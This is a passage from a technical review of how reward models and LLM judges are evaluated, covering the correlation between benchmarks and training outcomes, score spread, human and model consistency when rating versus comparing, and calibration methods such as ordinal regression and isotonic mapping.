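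Of the measures based on human preferences, pairwise accuracy predicted the votes best, and the benchmark built from these measures reached a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in ranking twenty existing chatbots barely predicted them. One likely reason is that training depends on individual choices, and averages over many prompts hide errors in those choices. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 model, which had once led RewardBench, produced the lowest-ranked chatbot of the nine, though that chatbot's score was too close to several others to distinguish them.

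With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked the best of many measures they compared. They also chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the RewardBench scores covered a narrow range, which makes any correlation with them unreliable. The training method used only the order of the responses to each prompt, so the experiment couldn't show any benefit from well-spaced scores.

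Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, replaced people with reward models so that they could run many more comparisons. They trained ten reward models on data in which they had reversed different shares of the labels. Each model in turn served as the true reward, and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The outcome was the share of the possible gain that a substitute achieved:

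The ratio is the change in true reward from training on the substitute, divided by the change in true reward from training on the true reward itself.

Pairwise accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share when the substitute chose the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it trained a language model with PPO. Substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. When the substitute chose among responses, accuracy was most informative if measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response. For PPO, which moves the language model further, pairs of a very good and a middling response were the most informative.

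Using five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly, from 0.64 to about 0.66 for choosing responses and from 0.64 to about 0.68 for PPO. Expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, had almost no predictive value (0.17 and 0.06). The ten models differed only in how many random errors their training labels contained, so the study provides little evidence about models with systematic faults such as a preference for length.

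Later work confirms the result for choosing responses but weakens it for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models by having them pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The paper also used 17 of the models to train language models with PPO. Reward models with low scores produced poor language models, but those that scored above about 50 all produced similarly good ones, even when the reward model scored 68.

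Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the language model, because they had been built from a different base model than the one being trained. Results were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

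For LLM judges that write out their reasoning, *R-Align* (2026) found that accuracy on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the models trained using them. A stricter score that also checked the judges' reasons correlated at 0.95. The judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that would weaken the first correlation. But it also means that accuracy couldn't distinguish these judges, while the stricter score could.

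### The spread of scores within a prompt

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores the responses that a language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues trained a language model on a perfectly accurate reward with compressed scores, and it learned slowly. They also proved a lower limit on training time. The limit is proportional to the variance of scores among responses to the same prompt, raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the limit.

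In the experiment, this variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. Pairwise accuracy had a correlation of −0.40 with that gain, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. These figures appear to come from only six reward models. One of them, the compressed reward, was designed to have perfect accuracy and a tiny variance, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule.

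A large spread in scores doesn't help if the order is wrong. Razin and colleagues tested four released reward models on several language models. Training with the reward model that had the largest spread raised that model's own scores the most but not the true reward, because the reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another. Two responses with very different scores may both be very unlikely under a particular language model, so the difference has no effect on training. This may be one reason for the mismatches that Malik and colleagues observed.

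Prompt offsets can affect training indirectly, because developers often rescale a reward model's scores to a standard overall variance. If 60% of that variance lies between prompts, only 40% remains for the differences between responses to the same prompt, which are the differences that training uses. These differences are then 0.63 times as large as they would be without offsets, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight β by 1.6.

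GRPO avoids this by dividing the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, but then scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 lead to the same updates as scores of 1, 2 and 3. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generators, whose reward models give almost the same score to every image made from one prompt. Training then magnifies trivial differences, and the scores keep rising while the images get worse. Ranking-trained models for text could cause a similar problem when all the responses to a prompt are equally good, because these models rarely give two responses the same score.

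Coarse scores, by contrast, can hide differences between responses. *Z-Reward* (2026) points out that a judge limited to whole numbers may give a 4 both to a response that deserves 3.8 and to one that deserves 4.2, and GRPO then treats them alike. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, the language model learns nothing from that prompt. Some developers therefore choose training prompts by how much the scores of their responses vary. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes this practice, and *MMR1* supports it with a proof that expected progress on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the variance of its rewards. Progress here means higher scores from the reward model, so a prompt can have high variance just because the reward model strongly prefers one style of formatting.

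## Do people and LLM judges judge better by comparing or by rating?

Agreement with human ratings is a good test of a reward model only if people rate consistently. Inconsistent labels also harm training, because the model learns the annotators' errors along with their judgment. If people are more consistent when comparing responses than when rating them, developers may want to collect comparisons even when they need scores. LLM judges often replace human annotators, so it also matters whether they are more consistent when comparing or when rating.

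### How ratings and comparisons go wrong

People use rating scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s each expert gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Scores varied this much even though all the experts had studied reference paintings for each score and could look at them again while rating. Part of the variation may reflect real differences between the paintings, since three panels of five experts rated different kinds of painting.

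A person's own use of the scale also drifts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers to rate on a nine-point scale how positive or negative words and short phrases were. When workers saw a term again, minutes to days later, they gave a different rating 37% of the time, and the two ratings then differed by 1.27 points on average. Changes were more common after longer gaps. A shorter scale would hide some of this drift but would produce more ties between items that people can tell apart.

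Comparisons avoid some of these problems, because a lenient annotator and a harsh one can still agree on which response is better. But they force a choice, don't record how much better the chosen response is, and can be affected by the order of the responses.

Comparing responses can produce more or less agreement than rating them, and it helps most when raters differ a lot in leniency and responses to the same prompt differ a lot in quality. Suppose a rating is the sum of true quality, the rater's leniency and random error, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If a new pair of raters scores each response, their ratings correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. Subtracting one rater's scores for two responses to the same prompt removes the leniency, but it also removes any quality that the two responses share. If all the variance in quality lies within prompts, two raters' differences correlate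 at 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. If only a fifth of it does, they correlate at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29.

### HelpSteer2's ratings and preferences

Wang and colleagues didn't let the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators call two responses equal, because they wanted the annotators to look closely at small differences. Agreement on the raw preferences was 0.489 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level and large disagreements count more than small ones. After filtering, it was 0.878, compared with 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings.

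Each filter removed disagreement, so the 0.878 doesn't show that people agree more when they compare. One filter raised kappa to 0.843 by keeping only the three most similar of each pair's three to five preferences and dropping pairs on which even these differed widely. Such a filter can produce agreement even when annotators choose at random. If five annotators each flipped a coin to choose a response, at least three would always agree, and keeping those three would produce perfect agreement.

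The second filter removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Removing the middle of the range of human ratings raises a correlation, while narrowing the range lowers it, as it did in *Artificial Hivemind*. Leaving out ties also raises simple agreement rates. According to *MindTailor* (2026), a 2023 experiment found that people agreed with each other about 63% of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 81% of the time without ties. Part of that increase comes from having fewer options, since random answers would match about a third of the time with three equally likely options and half the time with two.

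The 0.791 for ratings is also a filtered figure, because Wang and colleagues had selected the three most similar ratings in the same way. A fair comparison would be between the 0.489 and the raw agreement on ratings of the same responses.

The correlation of 0.90 between preferences and rating differences, reported in the first section, may be inflated, because annotators gave both in one sitting and may have chosen preferences to fit their ratings. The consistent preferences in 45.5% of equally rated pairs, also from that section, are hard to interpret, because annotators had to choose one response and the filter kept only their three most similar answers. Suppose annotators saw no difference and picked "slightly better" for one response at random. The three answers kept would be unanimous for 25% of pairs with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five. Chance could therefore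 account for many of the consistent preferences. The training results are better evidence that preferences add information, because real preferences improved a reward model and ratings converted into preferences did not.

The order of the responses had a small effect at most. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The ratings had almost the same imbalance (39.3% against 33.9%), so either the second response more often came from a stronger model, or the order influenced both the preferences and the ratings.

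### Experiments with people

Several experiments had people judge the same items in both formats. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared ratings of words with best-worst scaling, in which workers see four terms at a time and pick the most positive and the most negative. Zhao and colleagues had their experts rate paintings and then compare them in pairs. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested both formats on computer-generated gestures that accompany speech. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had the same professional translators judge the same translations in several ways.

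The studies use different measures of agreement, so the figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Items | Measure | Comparing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Words and short phrases | Correlation between two halves of the annotations | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings | Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| *To Rate or Not To Rate* | Gestures | Intraclass correlation | 0.77 | 0.62 |
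| Song and colleagues | Chinese–English translations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| Song and colleagues | English–German translations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.240 | 0.235 |

Comparing did better than rating every time, but the size of the advantage varies and partly depends on how the researchers counted. Best-worst scaling was as reliable as ratings with 30% as many annotations. But each of these annotations requires a worker to read four terms and answer two questions, which settle five of the six possible comparisons among the terms. If an annotation takes more than about 3.3 times as long as a rating, best-worst scaling saves no time. The method helped most with phrases such as "nothing wrong", where a negative word has a positive meaning. For positive phrases of this kind, scores from the two halves of the annotations correlated at 0.79 under best-worst scaling and 0.17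 under ratings.

For the paintings, Zhao and colleagues emphasise a larger gap than the one in the table. They turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of 50 paintings, and the experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1). But each ranking from comparisons used 612 judgments, compared with 50 for each ranking from ratings. The kappa figures are fairer because the researchers converted the ratings into outcomes for the same 612 pairs. The experts also rated the paintings at least two days before comparing them, so familiarity may have helped the comparisons.

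The comparisons of paintings took about 108 hours of expert time, or roughly 7 hours per expert, and the ratings took about 7 hours, or half an hour per expert. The rankings of two experts correlated at 0.739 on average when they came from comparisons and 0.621 when they came from ratings. If we treat these correlations as the reliability of one expert's judgments, averaging two experts' ratings would raise it to 2 × 0.621 / (1 + 0.621), or 0.77. Two experts rating for half an hour each would then order the paintings about as reliably as one expert comparing them for seven hours. Fewer comparisons might have been nearly as good, but higher agreement doesn't necessarily make comparisons the better use of experts' time.

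In other settings, comparing is faster. Participants in the gesture study finished each page about six seconds sooner when they compared. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparing faster in an experiment with eight people, who agreed more when they compared. It converted ratings into pairs and left out equal ratings, so ties from coarse ratings can't explain the higher agreement.

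Song and colleagues' experiment helps show whether comparing has an advantage because translators see both translations or because they choose between them. In the rating format, translators see one translation at a time and mark the type and severity of each error, which determine the score. In the plain comparison, they see two translations and choose the better one or call them about equal. In a third format, they see both translations but still mark the errors in each. This third format had the highest agreement, with an alpha of 0.251 for Chinese–English and 0.359 for English–German, so seeing both translations seems to help more than choosing between them.

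One reason is that translators often mark an error in one text and overlook it in another. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to each prompt one after the other, so their ratings may already have some of this added consistency.

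### Why machine translation moved to ratings

Machine translation evaluation moved from comparing to rating, even though people agree more when they compare. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes this change at the field's annual competition. Until 2016, the official method was for annotators to rank five systems' translations of the same text. The organisers then tried direct assessment, in which an annotator scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100, and made it the main method in 2017.

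One reason was the time ranking took. Graham (2016) estimated in *Direct Assessment* that ranking took about 8 hours of work per system and that direct assessment might need about 2.5. The two methods also ordered the systems almost identically, with correlations from 0.920 to 0.997 across seven translation directions. But these correlations compare system averages, so they don't show that people score single translations as reliably as they rank them.

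Ratings also seemed likely to fix two problems with rankings. A ranking doesn't show how close the best system's translations are to perfect. A system's results also depend on what annotators happen to compare it with, since it loses more often to a human translation than to a poor competitor.

Direct assessment only partly solved the second problem, because raters adjust their use of the scale to the quality they usually see. To correct for leniency, the organisers subtracted each rater's average from their scores and divided by the standard deviation. Knowles shows that this makes ratings relative again. A score of 50 becomes 0 if a rater gives four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75, but it becomes 0.39 if the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. Unless raters score some of the same texts, the correction treats a harsh rater the same as one who happened to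 get bad translations. In simulations with the competition's data, the presence of an unusually good or bad system changed how the others ranked.

Comparisons order items more consistently than ratings, but ratings remain useful for setting the scale. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to convert comparisons of paintings into scores from 1 to 5. With comparisons alone, which left the scale partly undetermined, the two methods' scores differed by 0.282 on average. The difference fell to 0.157 when the researchers used the ratings that experts agreed on as fixed points.

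### Attractive features that don't matter

LLM judges don't get tired, but comparing can make them more sensitive to irrelevant features. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded which of two chatbot responses each judge preferred. Then they had a language model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and told it not to change the facts or correct mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten response, they counted a flip.

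The researchers ran the test in two formats. In one, the judge saw both responses and chose the better one or a tie, and the researchers combined its answers from showing the responses in both orders. In the other, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 7. Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and scores in about 9%, with little difference between the three kinds of rewriting.

Each prompt in a second dataset gave three formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, so that a program could check whether a response followed them. The researchers created pairs of responses that both followed every instruction and differed only in style. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right answer was a tie. The table shows the flips on the chatbot responses and the ties on these equally good pairs.

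| Judge | Flips, scoring | Flips, comparing | Ties, scoring | Ties, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Comparing makes this error more likely because it draws attention to differences. If both responses follow all the instructions, they differ only in style, and the judge picks a winner by style even though it could have called a tie. A judge that scores one response at a time can check it against the instructions and has no second response to compare its style with.

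Some of the gap may come from scores being less sensitive to any change, relevant or not. For example, a response that already has the top score can't score higher for sounding confident. Tripathi and colleagues also describe their scores as averages weighted by the judge's probabilities. Such averages would almost never be identical, so the high tie rates suggest that they rounded the scores, which would hide small effects of style.

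Their third test partly addresses this objection. It paired a response that followed all the instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Making the worse response more assertive sharply reduced the two larger judges' accuracy when they compared the responses, especially if the worse one broke only one or two instructions. Their accuracy stayed about the same when they scored the responses, so scoring still detected which one followed the instructions better.

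Instability may explain another part of the flips. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small GPT models judge the same pairs repeatedly. On a ten-point scale, the models' average scores for the first and second responses differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. When asked to compare, the models still named winners, and the winner often changed when they repeated the comparison, even where the scores were nearly equal. A neutral rewrite of the losing response would show how many of Tripathi and colleagues' flips come from the attractive style itself.

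### Judging videos of robots

In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the opposite with a 4-billion-parameter model they trained to judge videos of robots carrying out tasks. The model can score a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5, or say which of two videos shows more progress. It can also rate or compare answers to questions about the videos. On 1,000 test items, its comparisons had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with human judgments, and its scores had a correlation of 0.42.

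Training on comparisons can't fully explain this advantage. RoboReward, an earlier model of the same size, was trained only to give scores, yet its comparisons also agreed better with people than its scores did (0.49 against 0.38). The same was true of every other model in the test.

However, the two correlations may not measure equally hard kinds of judgment. Scoring requires a common standard for different tasks, while a comparison involves only two attempts at the same task or two answers to the same question. Inconsistent standards across tasks could lower the scores' correlation, just as prompt offsets do. A five-point scale also produces many ties. To find out whether comparing improves the judgment itself, the researchers could derive a winner from each pair of scores, then test both that winner and the direct comparison against the same human preference.

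Comparing and rating sometimes lead to different judgments. In the training data, which came from a language model, a pair's scores contradicted the direct comparison 20% of the time.

### Averaging over a judge's possible ratings

Ratings seem weak partly because of how researchers read them. Before an LLM judge writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The usual method takes the most likely number and discards the rest. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, instead average all the numbers, weighting each by its probability. In one of their examples, two stories both have a most likely rating of 5, but their averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first story ranks higher.

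Both methods were tested with four judges on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses with human preferences. The average was more accurate at identifying the preferred response in 92 of 120 comparisons between the methods. These comparisons included judgments of single responses and of pairs.

When judges rate single responses, nearly all of the gain from using their average ratings instead of their most likely ones comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counts as half right. The average ratings picked the correct response in 72% of those pairs, so breaking the ties should raise accuracy by 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. Accuracy actually rose by 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and accuracy rose by 7.1.

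A finer scale isn't a good substitute for averaging. When GPT-4o rated from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, its most likely ratings tied slightly more often, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first often made its judgments worse, because it then put most of its probability on one number, which left little to average.

The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judge rates each response separately, rates both in one prompt, or directly chooses between them. Each figure is the better of the results with and without written reasoning.

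| Judge | Single ratings, most likely | Single ratings, average | Both rated together, average | Direct choice, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 72.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2, 7 billion | 66.0% | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |

Only the strongest judge did best with a direct choice. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing requires a more capable model because it has to consider two responses at once. Using the most likely rating instead of the average would have understated Llama's advantage when rating rather than choosing, at 3.3 points (72.2% against 68.9%) instead of 5.1. On MT-Bench, however, Llama and Mistral did better when they rated both responses together than when they rated them separately.

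### What would reconcile the results

Comparing may make a judge more sensitive to every visible difference, whether or not it matters, which would fit both the flipped preferences and the robot videos. Suppose a judge that rates two responses separately rates the first one higher with probability sigmoid(q + s), where q is the first response's advantage in quality and s is its advantage in style. If comparing triples the effect of both, the probability becomes sigmoid(3q + 3s).

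| Advantage in quality | Advantage in style | Picks the first response when rating | When comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 38% | 18% |

In the first row, comparing makes the judge more accurate. In the second row, the responses are equally good, and comparing makes an irrelevant preference look like a strong one. In the third row, the better response has the less attractive style, and comparing makes the judge wrong more often. Two videos of a robot probably differ mainly in how well the robot did, as in the first row. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately created pairs like those in the second and third rows.

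The judge's size alone can't explain why the results conflict, because a small model was better at comparing than scoring in the robot study, while large models were easily distracted in Tripathi and colleagues' tests. Datasets also differ too much for results from separate studies to be compared. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had language models rate texts from 20 datasets but didn't test comparisons. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings on a graded scale averaged 0.50, but ranged from 0.17 on one set of translations to 0.82 on solutions to maths problems.

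A decisive experiment would use the same judges and the same pairs in both formats, and vary quality and style independently. It would average the judge's ratings without rounding them, allow ties in both formats, and include neutral rewrites to measure instability. People would also both rate and compare the responses, so that each kind of output could be tested against each kind of human label. If the explanation is right, comparing should work better than rating when quality differs and style doesn't, and its advantage should shrink and then reverse as the worse response's style becomes more appealing.

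## Can one model both rank and rate well?

To both rank and rate well, a model must order the responses to each prompt as people would and give scores that mean the same thing on every prompt. Ordinary regression partly achieves this. On HelpSteer2, it ranked responses about as well as the ranking losses did, and the best ranker started from a regression model. On HelpSteer, training on each prompt's mean rating improved selection.

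Other methods try to do better by changing the loss, converting the scores after training, or combining both kinds of judgment in one LLM judge. Whether they can correct prompt offsets depends largely on their labels. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't constrain the offsets under any loss, so at least some of the labels have to describe single responses.

### Ordinal regression

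Squared error treats the levels of a rating scale as equally far apart. Ordinal regression assumes only that they are in order. On a scale from 1 to 4, the model predicts three probabilities: that the rating y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up three yes-or-no predictions:

loss = −Σ ln P(y > k) over the levels k below the true rating − Σ ln(1 − P(y > k)) over the other levels,

where k runs from 1 to 3. To get a single score, developers add the probabilities to the lowest rating:

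score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, the score is 3.05. When the true rating is 3, the loss is −ln 0.95 − ln 0.80 − ln 0.70, or 0.63. Every response has its own target, so adding a constant to a prompt's scores changes the loss, as it does in ordinary regression. In the final score, though, the ratings are equally spaced again, because a step from 1 to 2 adds as much as a step from 3 to 4.

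*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this loss to learn from real conversations without hiring annotators. It took chats from WildChat, a public collection, and treated each user's next message as a judgment of the previous response. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted these messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral cases and numbered the other four levels 1 to 4, which gave about 186,000 labelled responses.

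Such feedback is sparse and noisy. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected only 572 labels of this kind, but this raised the share of test pairs in which the smaller of their two models preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. When the user's message was unclear, the instructions let gpt-oss-120b judge the response itself, so some labels reflect its judgment rather than the user's.

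WildReward ranks fairly well although it was never trained on preference pairs. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 86.0% on RewardBench, where eight other reward models scored between 84.8% and 95.1%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model scores correct answers higher despite differences in style and length, it scored 69.7%, and the best of the others scored 62.8%.

Peng and colleagues also tested calibration. They fitted a sigmoid curve on half of a set of response pairs to convert the gap between two scores into a confidence. On the other half, the confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 2.76% on average, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. The test compared responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't show that a score of 3 means the same thing on two prompts. ArmoRM also learned from absolute ratings, so the comparison isn't evidence against ranking losses.

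Their cross-prompt test is more relevant. It contains 948 responses from different conversations, each labelled positive or negative, and measures how often a randomly chosen positive response outscores a randomly chosen negative one. Prompt offsets can lower this figure. WildReward clearly beat the conventional reward models, but those models were trained on different data, while WildReward's training labels came from nearly the same procedure as the test labels. Two of the researchers did remove doubtful negative labels from the test by hand. WildReward's advantage could therefore come from the ordinal loss, from labels on single responses, or just from familiarity with this kind of feedback.

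### A distribution over quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that learns a rating scale mainly from comparisons. For each response, the model assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 9, using the language model's own probabilities for those digits. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is then

P(chosen wins) = Σ P(chosen gets s) × P(rejected gets less than s),

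where the sum runs over all ratings s. Suppose the chosen response gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and the rejected one gets a 6 or a 4 with probability 0.5 each. A 7 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the difference between two ratings follows a logistic distribution of fixed spread, so only the average difference can vary from pair to pair. The more general model can also represent uncertainty as a wide distribution, or disagreement among annotators as a distribution with two peaks.

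However, a fixed scale from 1 to 9 doesn't remove prompt offsets. If the model assigns 100% probability to a 2 for the chosen response and a 1 for the rejected one, the loss is zero, just as it would be for a 9 and an 8. Comparisons alone therefore don't determine where on the scale the two responses fall.

The paper's solution is to add coarse quality labels, which place bad responses between 1 and 3, normal ones between 4 and 6, and good ones between 7 and 9. For a pair labelled good and normal, a basic version of the method counts only the probability that both responses fall in their proper ranges, so ratings of 2 and 1 no longer count. This version does not push the scores apart within those ranges, so the final version counts more rating combinations to restore that push. The final version can also train on both pairs with quality labels and pairs without them.

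With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, the probabilistic loss ranked responses more accurately than the Bradley-Terry loss, by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points depending on the benchmark. Adding quality labels hardly changed the average over four benchmarks (from 74.2 to 73.9), perhaps because an AI system had assigned most of the labels with only light correction. On role-playing conversations with more careful labels, adding them raised the overall score from 68.1 to 70.2, compared with 67.9 for a Bradley-Terry model with a margin. Three of the four measures in that score depend on whether the top or bottom response has the right quality label, which favors a model trained on such labels.

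The quality labels made the scores more meaningful. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The model trained only on comparisons generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5, which fits the earlier evidence that offsets are partly informative. Adding quality labels moved the good responses to 7–9 and the bad ones to 1–3. But the test included no middling responses, and separating the extremes is much easier than matching human ratings across the whole scale. Three quality levels also don't determine how far apart the scores should be for responses within the same level.

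### Fitting a curve after training

Developers can also convert a reward model's scores into ratings without changing the model. They have people rate a small sample of responses, then fit a curve from scores to ratings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) sorts such methods partly by the curves they allow. An affine map multiplies every score by one number and adds another. A monotone map can bend but never decreases. Isotonic regression finds the monotone map with the smallest squared error, and that map usually looks like a staircase. A quantile map matches the distribution of scores to the distribution of human ratings, so a score higher than 90% of the model's scores becomes a rating higher than 90% of the human ratings.

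Fitting a curve that maps a model's scores to human ratings can completely correct uneven spacing. In the earlier example, responses rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 received scores of 0, 6.9, 7.3 and 7.7. Isotonic regression converts these scores to exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4, which raises Pearson's correlation with the ratings from 0.83 to 1.

The table shows several corrections applied to the earlier example of three prompts with offsets of 4, 0 and −4.

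| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Model scores | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | −1, 0, 1 | 2.67 |
| Best straight line | 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 3.8, 3.6, 3.4 | 0.89 |
| Isotonic regression | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.89 |
| Separate shift for each prompt | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 |

The best-fitting straight line slopes downwards, so it reverses the order of every prompt's responses. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order, so it gives all nine responses a 3. Both corrections cut the error by two thirds but destroy a perfect ranking, so a lower error after calibration doesn't prove that the scores have become more useful.

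Applying the same increasing curve to all of a reward model's scores cannot improve how it orders responses from different prompts, because the scores stay in the same order. Shifting the scores by a different amount for each prompt would work, but this requires the prompt's average human rating, and a new prompt has no ratings.

Even an affine map needs a reasonable amount of data. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fits a separate affine map for each rating criterion to the scores of two trained LLM judges, then correlates the mapped scores with human ratings over all criteria together. With fewer than about 40 to 80 human-rated items, the maps lowered the correlation. This can happen because each criterion gets its own shift, and errors in those shifts act like offsets. For one judge, the maps never helped, however many items were used to fit them.

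### Using more information than the score

A correction can remove an offset only if it uses information besides the score. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) trains regression models to predict human scores from an LLM judge's score and its written explanation. Two responses that the judge scored 4 can therefore get different predicted human scores.

In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that each response has one hidden human score that explains both people's ratings and their comparisons. They model an LLM judge's deviations from that score as a linear function of measured features. Prompt length could be one such feature, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models' scores fell as prompts got longer, while human scores hardly fell. Such a correction could remove the part of the offset that prompt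 length explains, but not the part with unmeasured causes.

In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) used an LLM judge's answers to other questions as the extra information. They asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each conversation in which an assistant helped a user with computing problems. Eight were about specific qualities, such as conciseness and the choice of citations, and the ninth was how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. A small neural network used the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave each possible answer to predict a particular person's ratings. They trained it on 741 sets of ratings that 24 people gave to simulated conversations. The table shows how well several methods predicted satisfaction in 223 real conversations, measured by root mean squared error.

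| Prediction | Error | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average rating in the training data | 0.82 | undefined |
| GPT-3.5's average satisfaction rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same answer after recalibration | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Answers to all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's own satisfaction rating had a larger error than guessing the same score every time, and recalibrating it barely helped. The other eight questions added most of the useful information.

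The size of the improvement is uncertain because the errors and correlations are inconsistent with each other. On the simulated conversations, the nine-question method had an error of 0.396, compared with 0.82 for the constant guess. An error that low requires a pooled correlation of at least 0.88, but Hashemi and colleagues report 0.40. Averaging the correlations over separate raters could produce this mismatch. The correlations are the more cautious measure, and they show a clear but modest gain.

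Much of the gain came from learning how each person uses the scale. Without settings for individual raters, the correlation on real conversations fell from 0.35 to 0.20. Raters have offsets, much like prompts, but rater offsets are easier to learn because each person had rated about 31 of the simulated conversations. The network was also tested only on the topic it had trained on.

A correction that adds information from explanations or other answers can change the order of the responses to a prompt, unlike a curve that always rises. Developers who use such a correction need to measure pairwise accuracy again.

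### Judges trained in both formats

An LLM judge can learn both to rate responses and to compare them, since both outputs are text. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built such a judge by merging two models. They started with 100,000 rated responses, one at each rating from 1 to 5 for every instruction. Pairing the five responses gave ten comparisons per instruction, or 200,000 in total, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation of how the responses in each pair differed.

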